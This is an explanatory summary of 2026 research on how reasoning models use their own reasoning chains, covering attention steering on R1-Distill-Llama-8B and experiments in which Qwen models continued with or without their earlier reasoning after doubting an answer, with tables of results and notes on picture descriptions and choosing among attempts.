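*How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) studies how a reasoning model's final answer attends to its reasoning chain. Its method steers R1-Distill-Llama-8B towards attending to key passages, including phrases such as "wait". Of 100 school problems that the model had solved by checking itself, it still answered 97 correctly under steering. This doesn't show whether the words after "wait" attend to the question. An experimenter could test that by masking the question, and its restatements in the chain, from those words only.

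Guo and colleagues kept the raw inputs available and removed the earlier reasoning instead. They stopped two Qwen models just after each had noticed a conflict with its preferred answer. The model then continued either with its earlier reasoning or with only the picture, the task and standardised notes on the evidence and the conflict. These are the results for the cases where the preferred answer was wrong:

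| Model | Earlier reasoning | Kept the wrong answer | Found the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | Kept | 34 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | Removed | 15 of 60 | 11 of 60 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Kept | 21 of 44 | 5 of 44 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Removed | 4 of 44 | 7 of 44 |

When both models could still see their earlier reasoning, they often kept an answer they had just found reason to doubt. Removing that reasoning made them give up the answer much more often, but they usually replaced it with another wrong one. The increases in right answers were small enough to be due to chance. Removing the reasoning also seemed to cause more errors when the preferred answer was right, from 1 to 4 of 22 cases for Qwen 3.7 Plus and from 4 to 9 of 31 for Qwen 3.8 Max.

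The models had the picture in every condition, so access to the raw inputs wasn't enough to correct the error. They may have misread the picture. When Guo and colleagues added a written description of the picture's contents on 100 puzzles, accuracy rose from 47% to 61% for Qwen 3.7 Plus, from 63% to 73% for Qwen 3.8 Max and from 39% to 55% for Claude Opus 4.8.

More attempts produced more right answers, but the model didn't always choose them. When Qwen 3.7 Plus made three fresh attempts without its earlier reasoning, at least one was right for 16 of the 60 puzzles. When asked to pick among its attempts, it chose a right one for 10 of those 16, one fewer than it had solved with a single fresh attempt.

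Guo and colleagues tested newer models than von Recum and colleagues did, but turned thinking off for several of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. Qwen 3.7 Plus also had thinking turned off in the experiment with the earlier reasoning, and Qwen 3.8 Max used the minimum amount of thinking. None of these studies plants an error in the full thinking passage of the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether those models go back to the question when they doubt a step.
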